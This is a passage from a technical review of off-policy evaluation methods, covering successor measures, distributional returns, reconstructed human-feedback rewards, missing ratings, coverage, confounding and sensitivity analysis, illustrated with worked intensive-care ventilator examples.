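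In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) extend the link between importance weights and *successor measures*, the continuous-state version of the successor representation, to a family of policies. One trained model can then supply weights for any policy in the family. The identity they start from is exact, but the learned version needs corrections, so they force the weights to be positive, rescale them to average about one, and clip extreme values. They also set the weight to zero in states that don't appear in the logs. This avoids extrapolation, but any harm that occurs only in those states then counts as zero.

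### From average harm to the spread of harm

The calculations so far give averages, which can hide how unevenly a policy distributes harm. Suppose every patient under policy A spends 10% of their stay in danger, while under policy B one patient in ten is in danger for the whole stay and the rest never are. If each patient's score is minus the fraction of the stay spent in danger, both policies have a value of −0.10. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a common measure of risk, averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 40% of patients, it is −0.10 for policy A and −0.25 for policy B.

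*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother et al., 2024) presents a way to recover this spread for a new reward. Each patient's stay has its own occupancy measure, the discounted share of that stay spent in each state. These measures vary by chance, and the *distributional successor measure* is their probability distribution. For policy B, it puts 90% of the probability on "never in danger" and 10% on "always in danger". Multiplying a patient's occupancy measure by a reward function gives that patient's return, so the distributional successor measure gives the whole distribution of returns for any reward that depends only on the state.

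In principle, the ordinary successor representation determines the spread, if the analyst knows it exactly and from every starting state. The analyst could invert the table to recover the probability of each one-step move, then use those probabilities to simulate patients. Wiltzer and colleagues prove this, but note that the calculation is intractable for large problems.

They instead trained a set of neural networks, each of which generates states from one possible future. In one test, on a pendulum, they predicted the distribution of returns under four reward functions withheld from training, including one with a penalty for turning the wrong way. The predictions were much closer to the simulated distributions than those from a learned one-step model, whose errors built up over long simulations. They were also closer than a baseline that put all the probability on the true average return.

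The other environment was a grid where a random wind pushed a moving point towards the corners. Wiltzer and colleagues compared two policies under two new reward functions. Under one of them, the first policy had the better average and the second had the better CVaR at the 40% level. Their method ranked the policies correctly on both measures, which a method that predicts only averages cannot do.

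Both environments are simple, and the training data came from the policy being evaluated, so the experiments changed the reward but not the policy. Training also used stretches of five consecutive steps, which would need some correction if the logs came from a different policy. The pendulum model had 51 equally weighted networks, so it could not separately represent a group of futures with a probability below about 2%.

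### Why the reward must not be random

The distributional result holds only if a state always produces the same reward. Calculating an average doesn't require this, because the expected reward can replace a random one. For example, counting 0.2 reintubations for each day off the ventilator gives the right average. But a patient who spends one day off it has either no reintubation or one, and the calculation misses that variation.

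An occupancy measure averages out randomness, and it also loses information about separate visits. Wiltzer and colleagues construct two paths through states x₁ and x₂ after a common start. One path visits x₁ once and then x₂ twice, and the other visits x₂ once and then x₁ twice. At a discount factor of about 0.618, one earlier visit weighs exactly as much as two later ones, so the paths have identical occupancy measures. If each visit to x₁ gives an independent random reward with mean 0 and variance 1, and every other state gives no reward, the variance of the return is about 0.38 on the path with one visit to x₁ and 0.20 on the path with two. No formula based on occupancy alone can therefore give the correct variance for both.

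An analyst can often avoid the problem by recording the random event in the state. If "reintubated today" is its own state, the penalty for reintubation is no longer random. Wiltzer and colleagues also point out that the method extends to random rewards when a path can visit each state at most once, such as when the process has a fixed number of steps and the state includes the step number.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

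Successor features can evaluate a policy exactly only if the reward is in the *span* of the features, meaning it is a weighted sum of them. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy for other rewards, which is to use the closest linear fit to the logged data.

A small example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows how a reward can fall outside the span of the features. It has five states in a row, described by three features. State 1 has the features (1, 0, 0), state 2 has (0.71, 0.71, 0), state 3 has (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), state 4 has (0, 0.71, 0.71) and state 5 has (0, 0, 1). Each state has different features, yet an assessor can't penalize state 3 alone. Zero reward in states 1 and 5 forces the first and third reward weights to zero, and zero reward in state 2 then forces the second to zero, so state 3 must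 also have zero reward. With these features, DualDICE eventually estimated the importance weights more accurately than SR-DICE, although Fujimoto and colleagues expect that learned features would fix this.

Different states can also have identical features. Suppose the only feature in the ventilator data is whether the patient is off the machine, and the harm reward is −1 for each hour an unready patient spends off it. A tenth of the clinicians' off-ventilator hours involved unready patients, so least squares assigns −0.1 to every off-ventilator hour, whether or not the patient is ready.

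| | Harm from the fitted reward | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| New policy | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The fitted reward is exactly right on average for the policy that produced the logs, so checking it against the clinicians' record would not reveal that it misses half of the new policy's harm. Importance weights built from the same feature also give an estimate of −0.05, because they assign every off-ventilator hour a weight of 2.5 when the dangerous hours need a weight of 5.

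The blurring can begin before anyone chooses features if the records omit something about the patient. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the standard setting for these methods assumes fully observed states, and studies an extension to partly observed states.

Least squares is an especially poor choice for rare harms, because common states dominate the fit. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) identify this bias when rewards are used to select policies for simulated robots. Their alternative fit, which puts more emphasis on separating high-reward states from low-reward ones, did better than least squares on 42 of 45 humanoid-control tasks with dense rewards. The method keeps rewards in roughly the right order but rescales the weights, so it helps to choose a policy and doesn't give an assessor a rate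 of injury.

### Learning errors that one reward hides

Even when the features can express a reward exactly, the learned feature totals may be wrong. The error in the final value is the sum of the errors in these totals, each multiplied by its feature's weight. Suppose the analyst estimates the new policy's dangerous hours at 0.05 instead of 0.10 and gets the other two features right. The developer's score is still 0.50, but the assessor's score becomes −0.35 instead of −0.60, so the new policy now appears safer than the clinicians, who score −0.40. An accurate estimate under the developer's reward is therefore no evidence that the estimate under the assessor's reward is accurate.

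Theoretical bounds guarantee small errors in the estimated values only if the learned representation is accurate everywhere. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in values in terms of the error in successor features. For evaluating a fixed policy, *ABI* (2026) proves bounds that depend on the residual, which is the amount by which a learned representation fails to satisfy its own update rule. Analysts can measure residuals only where they have data. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in practice the quality of the representation depends on its size and on how well the training data cover the environment.

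Generative models avoid the problem of span because they don't need a fixed list of features. They sample the states a policy will visit, and the analyst can average any reward over the samples. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Difference Flows* that earlier models of this kind struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps, and that theirs remains accurate over horizons more than five times as long. Their model predicts distant states directly, whereas a world model simulates one step at a time and accumulates errors. At ten minutes a step, 50 steps cover about eight hours of ventilation and 250 steps about 42 hours. Some reintubations happen later than that, so an analyst might still need longer steps.

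Most successor-measure research from 2025 and 2026 aims to find a good policy for each new reward, which is called *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same approach to problems with competing objectives. In the widely used forward-backward method, a single list of numbers identifies both a reward and the policy trained for it, so entering a harm reward normally selects a new policy meant to avoid harm. An assessor, however, has to keep the policy fixed. A policy that a hospital or an outside developer submits will not usually belong to the family the model was trained on, so the assessor will need a successor measure learned for that policy.

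Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, likewise model the range of outcomes found in the logs and select the best one for each reward. The distributional successor measure describes one particular policy, which they consider a drawback but which is an advantage for someone deciding whether to approve that policy.

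## What if the new reward was never recorded?

The estimates so far require an analyst to work out the new reward for every logged step. This is possible for a reintubation penalty, because hospital records show when a breathing tube went back in, but not for a patient's distress if nobody asked about it.

| What the logs contain | Example | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything needed to compute the reward | Reintubations | Compute it at each step and use any estimator |
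| The reward for some episodes only, often as one total | Comfort ratings from patients who filled in a form | Spread each total over the steps and correct for who answered |
| Nothing | Distress that nobody asked about | Have people or a model label the logged decisions |

### One rating for a whole episode

Most estimators work best with a reward at every step, but people usually rate a treatment or a lesson once, at the end. The simplest approach is to use the rating as the last step's reward and set all other rewards to zero. Per-decision importance sampling then has no advantage over the trajectory version, and fitted Q evaluation has to propagate a single reward back through possibly hundreds of steps.

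Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, try to rebuild the missing per-step rewards. They assume that the rating G is a discounted sum of human rewards that nobody observes:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^{T−1} r_{T−1}

Many different sequences have the same sum, so they add a second requirement, that similar situations should have similar rewards. The procedure has four steps:

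1. Train a neural network to compress the history up to each step into a short list of numbers, from which other networks can reproduce the states, the training rewards and the final rating.
2. For each logged step, use these numbers to find the most similar steps elsewhere in the logs.
3. Train another network to read a whole episode and assign a reward to each step. Penalize it if the rewards do not add up to the rating, or if a step's reward is far from an even per-step share, (1 − γ)G, of the ratings in the similar episodes.
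4. Give the rebuilt rewards to an ordinary estimator.

*HOPE* (2023) had already rebuilt rewards from end-of-episode totals by averaging over neighbouring events.

Reconstructed per-step rewards can add up to the correct episode rating and still give a wrong estimate. Suppose each episode has two decisions, and people rate it 10 if the second decision is B and 0 if it is A. The logged second decision is B 10% of the time, and the new policy would choose B 90% of the time, so its true average rating is 9. If the reconstruction splits each rating evenly between the two steps, the first step's reward depends on the second decision, but per-decision importance sampling does not reweight that reward for the second decision. The expected estimate is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, and fitted Q evaluation gives the same answer. Leaving the whole rating on the last step would give 9 on average, with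 more noise.

The procedure is somewhat prone to this error because it pulls each reward towards an even share and uses later steps to set earlier rewards. The error moves the estimate towards the behaviour policy's value, so a harmful new policy can seem closer in value to current practice than it is.

### Tests with patients and students

Gao and colleagues tested the method on four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. A learned policy adjusted the strength of the stimulation every two seconds. Its training reward penalized a brain signal associated with the disease, as well as strong stimulation, which drains the battery. The human score came at the end of a session of at least 300 steps. Half of it was the patient's satisfaction rating, and the rest was based on hand speed and tremor. The researchers ran six target policies for each patient, each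 for more than 100 minutes, to find their true scores.

The training reward predicted the human score poorly. For all four patients, the policy with the lowest human score had the second-best training score of the six. The correlation between the two scores across policies was negative for every patient, ranging from −0.28 to −0.60. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the training reward consisting only of penalties, but adding a constant to make every training score positive would not change the correlations. The figures are rough because there were only six policies per patient, but they suggest that policies that did better in training tended to do worse for the patients.

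The second test used an automated tutor in a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, the tutor told the student to work alone, offered hints or showed the solution. It earned a training reward when the student's answer was at least 80% correct. The human score was the student's improvement between two exams. The logs covered 1,148 students from four years. In the fifth year, another 140 students used the tutor while it followed one of four target policies.

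In the third test, a language model asked questions about a picture it could not see, and a second model, instead of human raters, scored how much the answers revealed. The test used five behaviour policies and eight target policies.

The table gives the mean absolute error, first with the rating left on the last step and then with rebuilt rewards. The brain-stimulation figures are averages over the four patients.

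| Estimator | Brain stimulation | Tutoring | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.66 → 0.29 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.56 |
| Doubly robust | 1.12 → 0.21 | 1.03 → 0.86 | 0.72 → 0.63 |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 2.28 → 0.89 | 2.33 → 1.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.76 → 0.34 | 0.98 → 0.59 | 1.13 → 0.89 |

Rebuilding the rewards reduced the error in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For one patient, however, it raised the error of marginalised importance sampling from 0.45 to 0.87, which the averages don't show. Rebuilding the rewards also improved the ranking of policies in the brain-stimulation test, raising the average rank correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.7.

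The tutoring results are less useful than they look. The exam measure cannot exceed 1, so if the errors are in the same units, the smallest (0.57) is more than half of the largest possible improvement. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value still lost 37% to 41% of the best policy's value, about the same as without reconstruction. The true values are also uncertain, because the 140 students were divided among four policies, or about 35 each.

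None of these tests shows whether the method would detect a dangerous policy, because clinicians kept the stimulation within a safe range and screened out policies that might harm patients. The method also assumes that participants give the ratings themselves. Gao and colleagues say it would need substantial changes if third parties such as clinicians gave conflicting ratings.

### When only some people give ratings

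People who give ratings may differ from people who don't. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film site where people mostly rate films they like. If the logs contain only five-star ratings, comedy and horror will look equally popular whatever the viewers think.

Suppose 1,000 patients leave intensive care. Half were comfortable and would give a score of 8, and the other half would give a 2, so the true average is 5. If 80% of the comfortable patients fill in the form but only 20% of the others do, the logs contain 400 eights and 100 twos, with an average of 6.8. The usual correction divides each rating by the patient's probability of responding. The eights then count as 400 / 0.8 = 500 patients and the twos as 100 / 0.2 = 500, which brings the average back to 5.

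If whether a patient responds depends only on recorded facts, such as age, an analyst can estimate these probabilities from the logs. Wang and colleagues prove that their regression-based estimator then needs no correction. But if responding depends on the rating, the analyst cannot estimate the probabilities from the ratings alone. The analyst would see the same 400 eights and 100 twos if 800 patients had been comfortable, 200 had not, and everyone had a 50% chance of responding. The true average would then be 6.8, and the correction above would make the estimate worse.

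Wang and colleagues get around this with a *shadow variable*, which is recorded for everyone and is related to the rating, but has no further influence on who responds once the rating is taken into account. Suppose nurses check every patient and note any signs of distress. Among the patients who responded, 90% of the uncomfortable ones and 10% of the comfortable ones have such a note. If the same rates hold for everyone else, 500 notes among the 1,000 patients would mean that 500 were uncomfortable, and 260 notes would mean that 200 were.

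This fails if distress also discourages patients from responding for reasons the score does not capture, which an analyst usually cannot check from the logs. It also fails if some people never respond. For example, if nobody rates a film they dislike, there are no low ratings to count more heavily.

In Wang and colleagues' simulations, episodes with high rewards were more likely to be cut short. With 500 episodes, estimates that ignored this had an average error of −0.60, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the average error was about the same but the intervals were narrower, so they contained the true value only 82% of the time. The correction reduced the average error to about −0.02, and its intervals contained the true value roughly 95% of the time. The simulations were designed so that the shadow variable was valid.

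Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the patient's next state as the shadow variable, since the logs already contain it. From the steps with a recorded reward they learn a *bridge function* b(s, a, s′) that satisfies

E[ b(s, a, s′) | R, s, a ] = R

so that, whatever the true reward was, the function's average over next states equals it. They then use the function to fill in the missing rewards. This avoids dividing by small response probabilities, but the next state has to carry enough information about the reward. If states and rewards take a limited number of values, there must be at least as many possible next states as reward levels.

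They tested it on 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward was the improvement in an organ-failure score. They hid some of the rewards, mostly low ones, and compared each method's estimate with one from the complete data.

| Method | Error, 20% hidden | Error, 40% hidden | Error, 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge function | 0.05 | 0.58 | 2.66 |
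| Weighting by response probability | 1.20 | 2.77 | 9.59 |
| Ignoring the missing rewards | 1.59 | 3.00 | 9.44 |
| Filling them in with an ordinary predictor | 3.27 | 6.74 | 17.70 |

The complete-data estimates were between 2.3 and 2.9, so most of these errors are very large. The ordinary predictor did worst because it learned from the recorded rewards, which were too high, and used them to fill in the rest. The test also favoured the bridge function, because the state included the organ-failure score and the missing reward was therefore the difference between two logged numbers. Even so, with 80% of rewards hidden, the bridge estimate was 4.98, compared with 2.32 from complete data. Its reported standard error of 0.03 reflects variation between patients, not this bias.

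### Predicting a reward that nobody recorded

If nobody recorded the reward, an analyst can have people label a sample of the logged decisions, train a model to predict the labels, and average the model's predictions over the new policy's behaviour. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes estimators that plug in a learned reward as among the most popular for single decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) proposes model-based and model-free estimators that reuse feedback people have already given.

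If R̂ is the predicted reward and the occupancy measure μ_π is known, the error in the policy's value is

Σ μ_π(s, a) · [ R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) ]

An error in the predicted reward for a state and action affects the value estimate in proportion to how often the new policy visits that state and takes that action. But the labels come from the old policy's logs, so the model has the fewest examples where the new policy differs most from the old one.

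In the ventilator example, this can reverse a comparison. Suppose the harm is distress, and the model predicts its frequency correctly except when an unready patient is off the machine. Only about 20 of every 1,000 logged hours fit that description, so the model predicts a rate for them that is closer to the rates elsewhere.

| State and action | Clinicians' share of hours | New policy's share | True rate of distress | Predicted rate |
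|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not ready, on ventilator | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Not ready, off ventilator | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Ready, on ventilator | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ready, off ventilator | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Average over all hours** | | | | |
| Clinicians | | | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| New policy | | | 0.160 | 0.110 |

The new policy causes more distress than the clinicians do, but the model predicts that it causes less. Testing the model on held-out logs would show an average error of only one percentage point, while its error for the new policy is five points. More labels from the same logs would reduce that error slowly, and may not reduce it at all if the model has the wrong form.

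To find unreliable predictions, Sun and colleagues train several models and measure how much their predictions disagree. Disagreement suggests that there is too little data, and can identify the patients whose estimates are least reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that an estimate is reliable, because models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake.

Real measurements can correct the predictions, as in doubly robust estimation. In the example, unready patients off the machine make up 2% of logged hours, have an importance weight of 5 and show 0.5 more distress than predicted. The correction therefore adds 0.02 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the estimate, bringing it to the correct value of 0.160. An assessor would need true distress scores for at least a random sample of logged hours, perhaps from follow-up interviews. If the only scores are an expert's guesses, the correction reproduces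 the expert's errors.

Labels can also cover actions that the logged policy rarely took. A clinician or a language model estimates what would have happened under another treatment. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, warn that imperfect labels like these can make an estimate worse than using no labels. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate when such labels help. They use the labels only to train the reward model, which they correct with real logged rewards. If the behaviour probabilities are known and coverage is good, wrong labels make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

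For one action considered alone, their formulas imply that a very large batch of labels beats having none only if

ε² < (1 − b(a | s)) · σ² / n

where ε is the labels' average error, b(a | s) is the probability that the old policy takes the action, σ² is the variance of the real reward and n is the number of real outcomes already available to train the model. Suppose the old policy takes an action 10% of the time, and it succeeds half the time. With 10 real outcomes, the labels' average error must be below 0.15, and with 100 it must be below 0.05.

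Xiang and colleagues also developed a method for choosing which labels to collect on a limited budget. Compared with collecting none, it reduced mean squared error by 21% in a simulated clinical problem and by 11% in an education problem with labels from a language model. The typical size of an error fell by about 11% and 6%, respectively.

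## What must be true of the behaviour policy and the data?

Off-policy estimates rely on assumptions about how the logs were generated and the environment in which the new policy will run. An estimate can look precise even when one of these assumptions is false. Whether several of them hold also depends on the reward, so the same logs may be good enough for estimating time on the ventilator but not deaths.

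| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | Can an analyst check it? | Does it depend on the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The logs have no outcomes for some of the target policy's actions | Mostly | No, but the damage does |
| Correct action probabilities | The importance weights are wrong | Yes if the system logged them, otherwise partly | No |
| No confounding | Differences between patients look like effects of treatment | No | Yes |
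| A state that predicts what follows | Value functions and state-action weights are biased | Partly | Yes |
| A model that can represent the value function | Fitted Q evaluation is biased or diverges | Partly | Yes |
| A stable world | The estimate describes conditions that no longer exist | Only after deployment | Yes |

### Coverage

The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take, in every state that the target policy reaches, but it doesn't have to cover anything else. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes evaluating a policy easier than finding the best one, because finding the best one requires data on the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Logs may therefore be sufficient for evaluating a policy even when they cover too little to train one.

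If the behaviour policy is software with known probabilities, an analyst can check coverage by comparing its probabilities with the learned policy's. Coverage is harder to check when clinicians made the decisions, because their probabilities are unknown. If none of 200 similar patients received a treatment, the clinicians might never give it, or might give it once in 500 cases.

A high effective sample size doesn't show that the logs cover the target policy's actions, because an action that was never taken has no record and so no weight in the formula. The average weight is more informative, because it should be close to 1 for a single decision with correct probabilities. If it settles at 0.95, 5% of the target policy's decisions are actions that the logs don't contain.

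Suppose that the target policy does take never-tried actions in 5% of cases. Its harm rate is

0.95 × (harm rate for tried actions) + 0.05 × (harm rate for untried actions)

If the tried actions harm 0.4% of the patients who receive them, and the untried actions, given to the other 5% of patients, could harm nobody or everybody, the overall harm rate lies between 0.38% and 5.38%. More records of the same kind would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but would not narrow the five-point gap. A regulator with a 1% limit could not confirm that the policy meets it, even if the tried actions never harmed anyone. With a 0.4% harm rate for tried actions, the untried share would have to be below about 0.6% to confirm compliance. An analyst could still prove a breach if the tried actions harmed 2% of patients, because the overall rate would then be at least 1.9%.

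Calculating a range like this, when no amount of data would give a single answer, is called *partial identification*. The range can become very wide over a series of decisions. If a policy has a 5% chance of taking an untried action each hour, about 71% of patients will receive at least one within 24 hours, and the logs contain no direct evidence about what would happen to them afterwards.

How much it matters that an action is missing from the data depends on the reward. If the reward is minus one for each dose of sedative, an analyst can score an untried dose without knowing its effects, at least for a single decision. The analyst can't do this if the reward counts injuries.

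*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) applies the same reasoning to actions that are possible but very rare. It estimates the effect of treatment for patients with adequate coverage and assumes the worst and best possible outcomes for the rest. In simulations with poor coverage, its intervals were shorter than conventional ones and contained the true effect more reliably.

An analyst can narrow the range by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) develops bounds of this kind. *DOLCE* (2025) describes another option, which is to change the target policy to one that the data support. The estimate then applies to the new policy, so it is useful to a regulator only if the developer agrees to deploy that policy instead.

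### Rules that always give the same answer

Many public bodies use deterministic rules, which always recommend the same action for the same inputs, so their logs have no coverage of other actions. An advantage of these logs over clinicians' records is that no hidden factor influenced the recommendation if the system recorded all of the rule's inputs.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied such a rule in American courts. A risk-assessment tool scores people who have been arrested and gives judges a recommendation about release before trial. They wanted to improve the tool's rules without risking a worse result than the existing ones. The method has three steps:

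1. Where a new rule agrees with the old one, use the logged outcomes.
2. Where it disagrees, calculate the worst outcome that is consistent with the data and the assumptions.
3. Choose the rule with the best worst-case value.

The old rule agrees with itself everywhere, so its worst-case value equals its true value. The new rule's worst-case value is at least as high as the old rule's, and its true value can't be lower than its worst-case value. The new rule is therefore no worse than the old one if the assumptions hold. With a limited number of cases, this is true only with a chosen probability and up to a statistical error.

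The result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes in the second step. With no assumptions, the method gives little basis for changing the existing rule. The paper's supplemental appendix shows how to narrow the range of possible outcomes by assuming a limit on how quickly outcomes can change between similar people. Suppose the existing rule flags everyone with a score of 4 or more, and 10% of flagged people with a score of 4 are later arrested for a violent crime. If this rate can't change by more than three percentage points per point of score, it would be between 7% and 13% for people with a score of 3 if they were flagged, and between 4% and 16% for those with a score of 2. An analyst can check how quickly the rate changes above 4, but not below it, because the logs contain no flagged people with lower scores.

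An earlier draft applied the method to 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, and the safe rule changed with the weight given to a violent crime. An assessor who weighted it differently would have to repeat the calculation.

Stronger assumptions sometimes give a single answer instead of a range. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) shows that average effects can be identifiable without full coverage, including in studies where a cut-off score determines who gets treatment. Its assumptions are weaker than the linearity assumption that such studies previously needed to identify average effects.

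### Filling the gaps with predictions

*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye et al., 2025) used language models to predict what would have happened under other treatments. The data were hospital records of 1,622 patients who received intravenous potassium and 1,187 who received concentrated saline. Each prompt described a patient's condition over the previous four hours, listed the most relevant factors according to a medical reference work, and specified a dose the patient had not received. The model then predicted the patient's potassium or sodium level three hours after the infusion.

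A fixed formula turned each potassium level into a reward, which was 1 inside the normal range and fell towards 0 on either side. An analyst who wants to penalize high levels more heavily can apply a new formula to the same predictions, without querying the language model again. This works for any known reward that depends only on the predicted level. A reward for preventing irregular heartbeats would need other predictions.

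To test the method, they divided each set of patients into two groups. The first group provided the logs, and the second group's average reward served as the true value. The three splits were women and men, patients without and with a relevant disease, and patients on low and high doses. They then fitted a linear reward model to the logs, with and without the language models' predictions.

The predictions helped most in the split by dose, where the two groups' treatments overlapped least. They reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. In the split by sex, the error was already close to zero, and some models' predictions made no significant difference. The gains levelled off at about 700 predictions for potassium and 500 for sodium.

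Mandyam and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o1 was best for potassium, and two smaller OpenAI models were best for sodium. Averaging two models' predictions did not beat the best single model. Mandyam and colleagues suggest that analysts stop adding predictions once the combined data cover all doses about equally, but the predictions could still be wrong at that point.

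The direct test of the predictions used only doses that patients had received, because the results of other doses are unknown. The models sorted patients into clinical bands, such as low or normal potassium, with F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium, where 1 is perfect. These scores give more weight to common bands, so a model could score well while missing most of the rare, dangerous levels.

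### Synthetic patients and honest intervals

Predictions can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, combined real records with whole synthetic episodes, and developed two ways to calculate valid intervals. The one for a policy's average value works as follows:

1. Train a simulator on half of the real records.
2. Run the target policy in the simulator and average its total rewards.
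3. For each record in the other half, weight the real total reward by its importance weight, then subtract the simulator's average for the same starting state.
4. Add the average of these differences to the simulated value. Then swap the two halves, repeat, and average the two results.

Step 3 corrects the simulator's errors just as doubly robust estimation corrects a model's. The table compares this method with importance sampling on real data alone, and with a naive version that adds synthetic episodes without correcting them. All intervals are meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

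| Setting | True value | Real data only | Naive synthetic | Corrected synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control (simulated) | −429 | −2,139 to −210 | −808 to −754 | −2,106 to −188 |
| Sepsis treatment (simulated) | −0.56 | −1.68 to −0.10 | −0.002 to 0.006 | −1.45 to −0.26 |
| Running robot (simulated) | 1,976 | 1,814 to 2,096 | 970 to 1,122 | 1,821 to 2,103 |
| Potassium treatment (hospital data) | 0.746 | 0.31 to 1.50 | 0.711 to 0.719 | 0.29 to 1.48 |

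The naive intervals were very narrow, and all four missed the true value. The corrected intervals contained it, and in repeated runs they did so 96% to 98% of the time. Synthetic data made a clear difference only in the sepsis simulation, where the interval was about a quarter narrower than with real data alone, but ordinary doubly robust estimation without synthetic data was almost as good. On the hospital data, the interval was no narrower.

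The second method estimates the value for patients who begin in a particular state. It measures the differences between real and simulated episodes that start in that state, reweights those differences to match the target policy, and adds their range to the simulated value. Its intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of runs. On the hospital data, the intervals averaged 0.21 wide, compared with 1.16 for the first method, though the two methods estimate different quantities.

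Both guarantees still assume coverage. That assumption is doubtful in the hospital test, because the logs came from patients on doses below 20 units and the target policy came from patients on 20 or more. Mandyam and colleagues also cap the largest weights in practice, and their theory does not account for the bias this causes.

### Correct action probabilities

Software can log the exact probability of each action it takes, but analysts have to estimate these probabilities for clinicians. Errors in the importance weights multiply over a series of decisions. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight after 20 steps is 6.7 times too large.

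The PERRY study tested this in the 20-step stock-control simulation. The behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with a probability of about 0.091. The researchers raised the assumed probability of five actions and lowered that of another five by the same fixed amount, then counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true value in 50 runs.

| Error in each probability | Interval for one starting state | Interval for the average |
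|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.005 | 92% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 72% |

Fifty runs give only rough percentages, but an error of 0.01, about a ninth of the true probability, already seems to make the intervals less reliable. An analyst can check the estimated probabilities against how often clinicians took each action in records not used to estimate them. If the model predicts a 20% chance of treatment for a group of patients, about 20% of them should have received it. But the estimates can pass this test and still leave out something important that the clinicians knew.

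### Confounding can affect one outcome and not another

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* defines the absence of confounding in terms of a particular outcome. The decision-maker must not have relied on unrecorded information relevant to that outcome. The same logs can therefore meet the condition for one reward but not for another.

Suppose a group of ventilated patients have identical records, but the clinician thinks half of them look well and half look ill, and nobody writes this impression down. Suppose also that removing the tube today shortens the stay by two days and has no effect on survival.

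| Clinician's impression | Chance of removing the tube today | Death rate, whether or not the tube is removed | Stay if removed | Stay if not removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 80% | 10% | 6 days | 8 days |
| Ill | 20% | 30% | 6 days | 8 days |

Of the patients whose tube was removed, 80% looked well, so their death rate was 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The death rate among patients whose tube stayed in was 26%. An analyst who sees only the records would conclude that removing every tube would give a death rate of 14%, when the true figure is 20%. The analyst's estimate for length of stay would be correct.

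Neither more records nor a doubly robust estimator would correct the estimated death rate, because the weights and the model both omit the same factor. Testing the method on length of stay wouldn't expose the problem either.

Confounding can affect more rewards when there are several decisions. If the clinician's impression also predicts tomorrow's oxygen level, and oxygen is part of the state, the analyst will misjudge how often the new policy reaches each state. That can bias the estimate for any reward that depends on those states, even one with no direct connection to the impression.

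### How much confounding would change the conclusion?

An analyst can't tell from the records how strong an unrecorded influence was, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. This is called *sensitivity analysis*.

In the example, clinicians removed the tube for half of the patients, so each of these patients has an importance weight of 2. That is correct only if every patient had the same 50% chance. Suppose instead that unrecorded information could multiply or divide the odds of removal by up to Γ. A patient's correct weight could then be anywhere from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ. The estimated death rate is highest if the patients who died have the largest weights and lowest if they have the smallest. As long as the weights still average 2, the limits for moderate values of Γ are

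0.14 × (1 + 1/Γ) / 2 and 0.14 × (1 + Γ) / 2

| Γ | Lowest death rate | Highest death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 1.5 | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 35.0% |

The true value of Γ here is 4, because the clinician's impression changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 or 1:4. The range for Γ = 4 contains the true death rate of 20%, but the range for Γ = 1.5 does not. If a regulator's limit were 18%, we could conclude that the policy meets it only by assuming that Γ is at most about 1.57.

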